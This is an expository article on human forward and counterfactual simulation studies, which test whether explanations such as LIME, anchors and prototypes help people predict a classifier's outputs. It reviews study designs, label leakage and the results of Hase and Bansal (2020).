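# Human forward simulation studies: do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

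## What it means to predict a model

A forward simulation study measures how well people can predict a machine-learning model's output, and whether an explanation of the model improves their predictions. Researchers show participants some of the model's behaviour, ask them to predict its output on further inputs, and compare their accuracy with and without explanations. If the explanations contain information about the model that participants can use, their predictions should improve.

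Researchers run forward simulation studies because explanations of models are easier to produce than to check. A modern classifier or language model contains too many numbers for anyone to work out its behaviour by reading them, so researchers have invented many methods that turn some of that behaviour into words, pictures or rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field judged such methods largely on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". One of the stricter tests they proposed was simulation, in which a person has to predict what the model will do. The model being predicted is called the target model. The simulator is the person or program that tries to predict it, and simulatability is how well the simulator can do so.

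*Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to describe their own behaviour consistently, illustrates why prediction is worth measuring with an imagined chatbot that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an explanation of it is still useful, because a person who knows the rule can predict that the chatbot will refuse a harmless question about bomb shelters and answer a dangerous one that avoids the word.

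### A classifier and its explanations

The simplest target model is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Hase and Bansal (2020) trained one on excerpts from film reviews for *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which reports the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. Its input is a sentence such as "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and its output is "positive" or "negative". The classifier computes a probability for each class and outputs the more likely one, so it outputs "positive" whenever the probability of "positive" exceeds one half. Each review also has a true label, which records the sentiment the review actually expresses. On reviews held back from training, the classifier's output matched the true label 80.93% of the time.

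Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe an explanation of a prediction as text or pictures that convey how the parts of an input relate to what the model predicted. Their own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), only needs to run the classifier, never to look inside it. To explain one review, LIME makes many copies of it with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, so that each word gets one number. For a review $x$, LIME looks for the word weights $w$ that minimise

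$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the copy $z$, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words survive in that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short. The reader sees a handful of words with positive or negative weights, usually beside a constant called the baseline. The fit holds in the neighbourhood of this one review, and the printout has no indication of where that neighbourhood ends.

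LIME is an attribution method, meaning that it scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, researchers usually draw these scores as a heat map, or saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes one from the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. According to *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the bright spots are the pixels where the smallest change affects the score the most. They do not mark an object that the network recognised, though people often think they do.

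An explanation can also be a rule instead of a set of weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain the positive output on "This movie is not bad" with the rule that a text containing both "not" and "bad" comes out positive. Their method generates variants of the text that satisfy the rule, and accepts the rule if the classifier gives the same output on at least 95% of them, with high probability. It also prefers rules with large coverage, the share of all variants to which the rule applies. One of their objections to LIME is that a reader who sees a positive weight on "not" in "not bad" may wrongly apply it to "not good". A rule with stated conditions avoids that mistake, but it covers only the texts that meet those conditions. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) shows a four-word anchor for a restaurant review with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12,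 so the rule doesn't help a reader predict the output on the other 88% of variants.

Prototype explanations compare an input with known cases. Hase and Bansal's classifier is a neural network that turns each review into a list of numbers, measures its similarity to 40 learned prototypes for each class, and outputs the class of the nearest one. The explanation is that prototype and the words that were important to the match. For the review with the funny moment or two, the nearest prototype was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the important words were "but" and "funny".

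Lastly, a language model can write its reasons in sentences. One common form is the chain of thought, a step-by-step account of the reasoning, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests along with other kinds of explanation. Written reasons are the easiest kind to read but probably the least closely tied to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to sound convincing, with no guarantee that its text reflects how the model decided.

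### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the simulator sees explanations and then predicts the target model's output on a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim added "regardless of the true output", so the task is to match the model, including its mistakes. In the film review example, a participant first studies other reviews, each shown with the classifier's output and an explanation such as LIME's word weights. The participant then sees "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", without an explanation, and has to answer positive or negative. Someone going by the meaning of the sentence might well answer negative, but the correct answer is "positive" because that was the classifier's output.

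In counterfactual simulation, the simulator predicts the output on a changed input, after seeing the original input, its output and usually an explanation of that output. The participant now sees the same review, the classifier's positive output and LIME's word weights. "Funny" and "moment" have positive weights that add up to 1.04 with the baseline, and the one notable negative word is "sucks", at −0.23. Hase and Bansal then present an edited version: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". (The English is odd because a program swapped words for similar ones.) The positive words are still there and "bothers" is similar to "sucks", so the weights suggest that the output will stay positive, which it did.

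Doshi-Velez and Kim used "counterfactual simulation" for a task in which participants say what would have to change for the output to flip. Hase and Bansal instead asked participants to predict the model's output on prepared edits, because open-ended answers are harder to collect in quantity, and later studies have followed them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, applies this design to question answering by keeping a passage fixed and changing the question. The forward test is harder than the counterfactual test because participants must apply what they learned from several explained cases to an unrelated one, without an explanation of a nearly identical sentence to look at.

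### Simulation gain

Neither test says anything about explanations until it has a baseline. The usual measure is simulation gain, the simulator's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{\text{with}} = M(x_i)\bigr] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{\text{without}} = M(x_i)\bigr]$$

$M(x_i)$ is the target model's output on the $i$-th of $N$ test inputs, $\hat{y}_i$ is the simulator's prediction, and the bracket is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the true label.

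On the edited film review, participants with LIME or prototype explanations gave three correct answers out of six before they saw the explanations and five out of six afterwards, a gain of 33 percentage points. Six answers to one question, which Hase and Bansal picked to illustrate a success, are no evidence about either method. A gain near zero means the explanations did not help, though *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* notes that it can also mean accuracy was already high and had little room to improve. A negative gain means the explanations misled people.

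### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a study reports that people with explanations correctly predicted the film-review classifier's output 81% of the time. The classifier gives the true label on 81% of reviews, so people could get that score without understanding the classifier, by reading each review and giving its true label.

Subtracting a baseline does not fully solve this problem. Participants who know nothing about the classifier might simply judge the reviews themselves, and highlighted words might help them read more carefully, so that they find the true label 90% of the time instead of 70%. If their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, their agreement with it would rise from about 62% to about 75%.[^1] The study would record a gain of 12 points even though the participants had learned nothing about the classifier.

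[^1]: Agreement occurs when both are right or both are wrong, which gives 0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19 = 0.624 before and 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.748 after.

The remedy is to balance by correctness, testing people on equal numbers of inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Someone who always gives the true label then matches the model half the time, which is chance in a two-class task. The imaginary careful readers also score 50%, before and after. Hase and Bansal went further, using equal numbers of correct positives, wrong positives, correct negatives and wrong negatives, so that always answering "positive" scores 50% too. For the counterfactual test, they chose edits that left the output unchanged half the time, because otherwise always answering "no change" could score well.

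Balancing the sample between the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs has limits. With four classes, someone who always guesses the true label still scores 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The sample also differs from the inputs a user would meet, because errors make up 19% of the classifier's outputs but half of the test.

### Label leakage

An explanation can also reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal reproduce a LIME printout for a review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The true label is positive, but the classifier's output was negative. The printout lists weights for five words, from 0.15 for "look" to −0.18 for "cynical", and adds their sum, −0.13, to a baseline of 0.54. The total, 0.41, is LIME's estimate of the probability of "positive". Anyone who knows that a figure below one half means "negative" can predict the output correctly without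 reading the review.

This is label leakage, where the explanation reveals the output without conveying how the model works. Balancing by correctness doesn't prevent it, because the printed total reveals the classifier's output whether that output is right or wrong. Keeping the explained inputs separate from the tested ones helps, as in the forward test described above. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is about the original review, whose output the participant already has.

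Written explanations leak in a subtler way. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a simulator can name the output without seeing the input. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. "Exhaustion" is among the options, and a model-written explanation reads "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a collection of reasons for answers to common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, which covers judgements about how two sentences relate. They do not think that leaking makes an explanation bad, and they are surely right, since a good reason normally points to its conclusion. But leaking makes the raw gain hard to interpret, because a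 participant may have understood the model or may have copied the answer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and team accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg connect it to simulation through the explicit but undefended assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept a large gain and still doubt the explanation, since an explanation may happen to predict a model's results while having little to do with its computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the more generous view and uses a normalized form of the gain as a measure of faithfulness.

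Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also doesn't depend on whether the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

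Team accuracy is how often a person who makes the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation gets the *true* answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured it with 1,626 participants on book reviews, beer reviews and law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and teams with explanations did no better than teams that saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues also warn that tests in which people guess the model's prediction can mislead about team accuracy. For example, a person may know that the classifier will call a review positive without knowing whether to believe it.

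## The first prediction tests, 2009–2019

Prediction was first used to test explanations as one task among several. In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) studied systems that sense something about a user's situation and act on it. They showed more than 200 participants examples of such a system working, gave some of them automatically generated explanations, and then tested everyone's understanding, partly by asking them to fill in the system's output for given inputs. Participants who had read why the system behaved as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who had read why it did not behave in some other way understood it less well, but still performed adequately.

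Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, turned prediction into the definition. They call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their own method summarises a large collection of data by picking out examples. Prototypes are typical cases, and criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, the algorithm uses a function $k$ that scores how similar two items are, and computes for any item $x$

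$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity of $x$ to all $n$ items in the collection, and the second is its average similarity to the $m$ prototypes $z_j$. The algorithm picks prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the collection. It then picks as criticisms items where $f(x)$ is still far from zero, with an extra term that favours a varied set. On photographs of one dog breed, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

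Kim and colleagues tested prototypes and criticisms on four people. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal (red fox and kit fox, for example) and a new photograph, and the participant had to say which group the photograph belonged to. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when prototypes and criticisms represented the groups, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of randomly chosen photographs, and 56% with a full set of 100 photographs per species. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, at 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 minutes for prototypes and criticisms together and 1.86 for the full set.

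The random photographs were a good control because they show that the advantage didn't come from having fewer pictures to look at. But four people answered 18 scored questions each, for a total of 72 answers across four conditions, so the gap between the two best conditions was about two answers. Kim and colleagues reported three participants in their slides, and Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a machine-learning reading group, listed the tiny sample among the open questions. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well as the algorithm's.

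The pilot also did not ask participants to predict the output of a classifier that makes mistakes. The groups were categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the correct answer was always the photograph's true label. A participant good at telling foxes apart would have scored well without learning anything about a method.

### Two meanings of simulatability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "simulatability" for a property of the model itself. In the strictest sense, Lipton writes, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the person should be able to work through every calculation needed to produce the output in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep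 disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude.

A decision tree sends each input down one path of yes-or-no questions, so a person may be able to follow a single path through a tree that is too large to take in whole. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output. A linear model with thousands of features or an unwieldy list of rules can fail under either version, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than both of these models. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable.

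Lipton treats explanations such as saliency maps separately, as post-hoc interpretations, which may tell people something useful without showing how the model works. He gives the example of people's explanations of their own decisions, which are often informative even though nobody can step through a brain's calculations.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simulation as a test that researchers could run on people. They sorted evaluations of interpretability into three levels. At the most demanding level, experts use the explanation in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as forward or counterfactual simulation. At the least demanding level, researchers score explanations without human participants, using a formal proxy such as the number of features in the model. Simulation tests are cheaper than tests with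 experts and can draw on a bigger pool of participants. They also let researchers assess the general quality of an explanation without choosing a particular end goal.

As an example, they cite an existing test of this kind for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang and colleagues asked people to find a corrupted item among the model's real output. Someone who finds it has presumably understood what the real output looks like.

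A model can fail Lipton's condition for simulatability and still be predictable in Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test. Lipton's condition concerns how much computation a person has to do, while the test measures whether the person gets the answer right. Nobody can contemplate a list of 500 rules all at once, but a patient participant who has the list could work out every output and score 100%. Similarly, if the chatbot imagined earlier were a huge neural network, nobody could step through its calculations in a lifetime, but a person who knew its rule about the word "bomb" would predict its refusals perfectly. Doshi-Velez and Kim's test applies equally to a model that explains itself and to an explanation made afterwards for a black box (a model whose workings people can't see or can't follow).

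That generality caused trouble later. They describe forward simulation as giving participants "an explanation and an input", but don't specify whether the explanation may be about that same input. This hardly matters when the explanation is the whole model, which is the same for every input. But a LIME printout for the input being tested can contain the answer, a problem called label leakage.

Both meanings are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's sense and keeps its decision trees shallow so that a person can trace them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict a model's outputs. A paper may therefore call its model "simulatable" because the model is small, without testing the claim on people.

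*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats forward simulation as evidence about both an explanation's faithfulness to the model and its intelligibility, or how easily people understand it. Participants need both to do well, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the explanation was wrong about the model or people couldn't follow it.

### Models that people can read

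Testing small, visible models avoids this ambiguity. The explanation is the model itself, so it can't be inaccurate, and any failure has to come from the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested factors that might make an explanation hard to use, including the number of basic units, or "cognitive chunks", it contains. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several of these factors in controlled experiments.

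The study used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, written by hand to resemble those that machine-learning systems produce. Participants were told to help a system that recommends meals to an alien. The researchers chose an alien so that participants could not rely on what they knew about human tastes. Participants saw observations about the alien and rules describing its preferences, and answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they chose ingredients that would satisfy the alien. In verification questions, they judged whether a recommended meal would satisfy it. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with the meal.

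One experiment varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). Another varied the number of chunks, here meaning intermediate concepts that combine several observations. The rules either defined each chunk on a line of its own or left it implicit inside the lines that used it. The last experiment varied how often the same terms came up. Lage and colleagues then estimated how much each change added to the time people took and whether it affected their accuracy:

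| Change | Seconds added | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0 | none detected |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | none detected |
| One more chunk | 5.9 | none detected |
| Chunks left implicit instead of defined | −7.9 | none detected |
| One more repetition of terms | 0.9 | none detected |
| Verification instead of simulation | 4.1 to 15.4 | none detected |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation | 13.7 to 19.9 | lower in all three experiments |

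New concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines or repeated terms, whose effects on time were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Defining the concepts explicitly made people even slower, which surprised Lage and colleagues. Counterfactual questions were the hardest. The odds of answering them correctly were about half those for simulation questions in two experiments and about one fifth in the other.

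Lage and colleagues found no effect of complexity on accuracy, but their design may have hidden one. They recruited 150 people for each experiment but kept only 59, 62 and 70 of them, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The people who remained could already work with rules like these, so the experiments may not show when longer or denser rules become too hard for an ordinary reader. Lage and colleagues also told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty would tend to show up as extra time.

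*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing Lipton's condition directly. Its 1,000 participants had to work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions (which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability) and neural networks, both for a given input and after a small change to it. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose, and the results fit the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to interpret than neural networks. Since participants had everything they needed to compute the answer, a wrong answer could be an arithmetic slip by someone who understood the model. The scores may therefore understate understanding, especially for the models that need the most arithmetic.

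*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of these studies, with four pre-registered experiments and 3,800 participants in total. The target model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of features, that predicted apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups each saw a model with either two features or eight, and with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all the typical apartments.

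The groups with a model first saw its predictions for ten apartments, along with the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Simulation error was $|m - u_m|$, where $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_m$ is the participant's guess at it. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients had a clearly lower simulation error than the other groups (p < 0.001), as one would expect, because they could calculate its predictions in their heads.

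People who saw all eight coefficients, however, had the highest simulation error, higher than people who saw no coefficients and had only the examples to go by. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the same thing happened in their second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. It happened even though an eight-term sum is surely small enough to step through by Lipton's standard.

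Better simulation also did not help people use the model. On typical apartments, the group that could simulate its model best followed the predictions no more closely than the group whose model had eight hidden coefficients, although following them more closely would have improved everyone's estimates on average. Participants in the first experiment reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no effect on what they did, and the difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

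The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. There the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but people who saw the coefficients made worse estimates of the actual price. People who had no model made better estimates than people who had one.

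Two further experiments looked for the reason. In one, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they met the model, and then had the chance to revise each estimate after seeing its prediction. This let the researchers measure the "weight of advice":

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the revised one. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $800,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already examined the apartment before seeing all the numbers. In the final experiment, some participants also read a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual configuration, and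 for them the harm from seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload caused the harm, and the effect of the note fits that explanation well.

Unlike most early simulation studies, this one showed every group with a model the same predictions on the same apartments, so only the presentation of the model could account for differences between the groups. It tested laypeople and a linear model, so it's unclear how well the results apply to experts or to explanations of complex models. The results are still good evidence that people's ability to predict a model is a poor measure of their ability to notice when it is wrong.

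### Black boxes

The tests on black-box models are harder to interpret because an explanation of such a model leaves most of it out, and participants may reach the right answer without understanding the model.

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) ran a forward simulation test much as Doshi-Velez and Kim had described it. An explanation method picked words in a text as important to a classifier's decision. Crowd workers saw the text with those words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. Nguyen compared the results with a cheaper, automatic measure, in which a program deleted the words that the explanation ranked highest and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The two measures correlated moderately.

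The test did not use separate inputs for explanation and prediction. The highlighted words were selected because of the output that workers had to guess, so the highlighting could reveal it. This inflates the scores, probably most for methods that pick words with an obvious meaning to human readers. A method that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on an odd word, such as a director's name, would do worse on this test than one that highlighted "terrible", even if the first method's explanation was more faithful.

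Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about a picture. Participants predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or what its answer would be. They did better than chance, and they improved when they became familiar with the model by seeing its actual answers. The explanations then in use for these models, such as maps of the parts of the picture that the model weighted most, did not improve their predictions.

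Here too, the explanation was for the same question participants had to make a prediction about, so it could have leaked the model's answer. Leakage would make the explanations look more useful than they were, so it can't explain why they showed no benefit. The result could still be due to the particular explanations or model, and participants who already predicted fairly well may have had little left to learn from a heat map.

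The improvement from seeing the model's answers matters for every other study of this kind, because explanations normally arrive together with the outputs they explain. If one group sees explained outputs and the other sees nothing, the first group may do better just from seeing the outputs, and the researchers will credit the explanations. A fair comparison group has to see the same outputs without explanations, as the groups with hidden coefficients did in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

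Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2018 paper on anchors, the if-then rules described earlier, included a user study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw explanations of some predictions and then had to predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. They predicted more precisely and with less effort with anchors than with LIME's word weights or no explanation.

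In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 study of anchors, participants could answer "I don't know", and precision counted only the predictions they chose to make. This favours anchors, which state the conditions under which they apply and so signal when to abstain. Suppose one person answers two questions out of ten and gets both right, while another answers all ten and gets eight right. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 80%, although the second correctly predicted four times as many outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had good reason to measure precision, since it is useful to know when an explanation doesn't apply. They also reported how many inputs people attempted, and the precision figures need to be read alongside that number. Precision on self-selected questions can't be compared directly with accuracy in a study where everyone must answer every question, as Hase and Bansal required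 in 2020.

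## The 2020 experiment that isolated the effect of explanations

In each of the earlier tests on black-box models, participants could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Several tests showed people an explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict, and one let people skip questions. Hase and Bansal designed an experiment that avoided all these faults and used it to test five kinds of explanation. They made twenty comparisons of students' accuracy before and after seeing explanations, and found a statistically significant gain in two.

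### Two classifiers and five kinds of explanation

One target model was the film-review classifier described earlier, which Hase and Bansal built from 10,662 review excerpts. The other used tabular data about a person, such as age and education, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Its dataset covers 15,682 people. This second classifier, a neural network with two layers of 50 neurons, was correct on 83.49% of the records held back from training.

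Students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words or fields with their weights, the baseline and the total, and anchors gave an if-then rule. The prototype method showed the most similar known case and up to six features important to the match. This method requires a network built around prototypes, which lowered accuracy slightly, to 80.64% on reviews and 81.90% on records.

Hase and Bansal adapted the "decision boundary" method from similar methods for images. A program makes 10,000 random variations of the input and keeps those that flip the classifier's output. It picks the variation with the fewest changes and applies the changes one at a time, always choosing the one that moves the classifier's scores least. The student reads the score after each step and sees where the output flips. The fifth kind of explanation, the composite, combined the other four, on the theory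 that each would supply something the others lacked, but it kept only the last step of the decision boundary sequence.

### How the tests worked

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations use probabilities. They assigned students at random to one of the ten combinations of dataset and method until every combination had at least three full tests, then assigned the remaining students to the composite method. Two students failed a screening test on the method and procedure, and a third finished implausibly fast, leaving the 29 reported in the conference slides. Ten of the 29 returned for a second test with a different dataset and method, for 39 tests in total.

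The forward test had four phases:

1. Students studied 16 inputs, each with its true label and the classifier's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output on the same new inputs again.

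The change in accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4 is the simulation gain.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, students saw up to 32 inputs. For each one, they saw the true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the classifier's output on the edited version. In the second, they answered the same questions with an explanation of the classifier's output on each original input. A program made the edits by replacing up to five words in a review, or by setting one to three fields of a record to random values.

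Four design choices separate this experiment from the earlier ones:

| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Students never predict an input whose explanation they have seen | They read the answer off the explanation |
| Students first make predictions after seeing the same examples unexplained | Researchers credit the explanations with what the examples alone taught |
| The test has equal numbers of inputs the classifier gets right and wrong | Students score well by giving the true label |
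| Students must answer every question | A method looks good because students skip the inputs it doesn't cover |

Hase and Bansal say that no earlier evaluation had used the baseline without explanations. That seems right for explanations of black boxes, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had done something similar for a linear model by hiding its coefficients from some groups.

All students working on a dataset also saw the same inputs, so no method could benefit from an easier set of questions. However, another student answering the same questions adds less information than one answering new ones, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this widened their margins of error.

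### The results

The analysis covers 2,166 responses, 1,103 from the forward test and 1,063 from the counterfactual test. It includes only items that a student answered both before and after seeing explanations. Before seeing them, students correctly predicted the review classifier's output 62.7% of the time and the income classifier's output 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across both classifiers, their starting accuracy was 69.7% on the forward test and 63.1% on the counterfactual test.

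The next table shows the changes after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses in two ways, by dataset (pooling both tests) and by test (pooling both datasets).

| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
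| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

The two results in bold are significant at the 5% level. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised it on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = .032). The other p-values run from .122 to .952. No method produced a significant gain in the forward test, and the composite produced none in any column.

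Hase and Bansal's tables don't quite support their summary of the first of these results, that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data. The 11.25-point figure pools the two tests, and the paper has no separate forward result for LIME on the income records. The figure for prototypes similarly pools reviews and records, so the gain might come mostly from one of them.

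The slides show LIME's result as a rise from 70.74% to 81.99%. The 70.74% is the average for all the students who worked on the income records, whichever explanation they later saw. Hase and Bansal calculated the change from each group's own starting point, which they estimated with a statistical model that pulls unusual groups towards that average.

### An explanation that failed

Hase and Bansal's example of a success was the film review quoted earlier, with the funny moment or two. In their example of a failure, the classifier labeled the original review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After seeing explanations, students got 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on its first-round result.

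Neither explanation would have helped a student predict the model's answer on the edited review. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the rule no longer applied. LIME chose five words, including all three that the edit replaced, but gave each a weight smaller than 0.04 and started from a baseline of 0.91. Even if all five words had lowered the score, it would have stayed above 0.7, so a student who relied on LIME would have wrongly answered "positive".

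The decision boundary method showed a variation that was classified as negative, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". But students could not tell whether the edited review resembled this variation in the ways that mattered to the classifier. The prototype was a review praising a director for working around a screenplay's sappier elements, and the printout marked no words as important to the match.

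Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations must distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. An anchor gives a sufficient condition for the output, but a student predicting the output for an edited review needs to know which parts of the original the output depended on.

### Whether students could tell which explanations helped

Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.78 on reviews and 5.36 on records, but it improved prediction accuracy on reviews by only about one percentage point. The composite also got above-average ratings on both datasets, although its accuracy gains were not significant on either.

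Hase and Bansal tested whether students were more likely to answer correctly on the counterfactual test when they had rated the explanation highly. They found no evidence that ratings predicted success. On reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points (95% interval, 640 answers). On records, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3 points (515 answers).

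Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown there is no association. At the upper end of their intervals, an explanation rated 6 would go with accuracy about 15 points higher than one rated 3, which would make ratings quite informative. But the result does undermine the practice of asking people whether they like an explanation and treating the answer as evidence that it helps them. That practice needs some evidence of a link between ratings and accuracy, which Hase and Bansal looked for and did not find.

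### Two significant results out of twenty

If no explanation had any effect, each comparison would have a 5% chance of coming out significant, so twenty comparisons would produce one false positive on average, even though the comparisons overlap. Hase and Bansal got two significant results, and they mention no correction for the number of comparisons.

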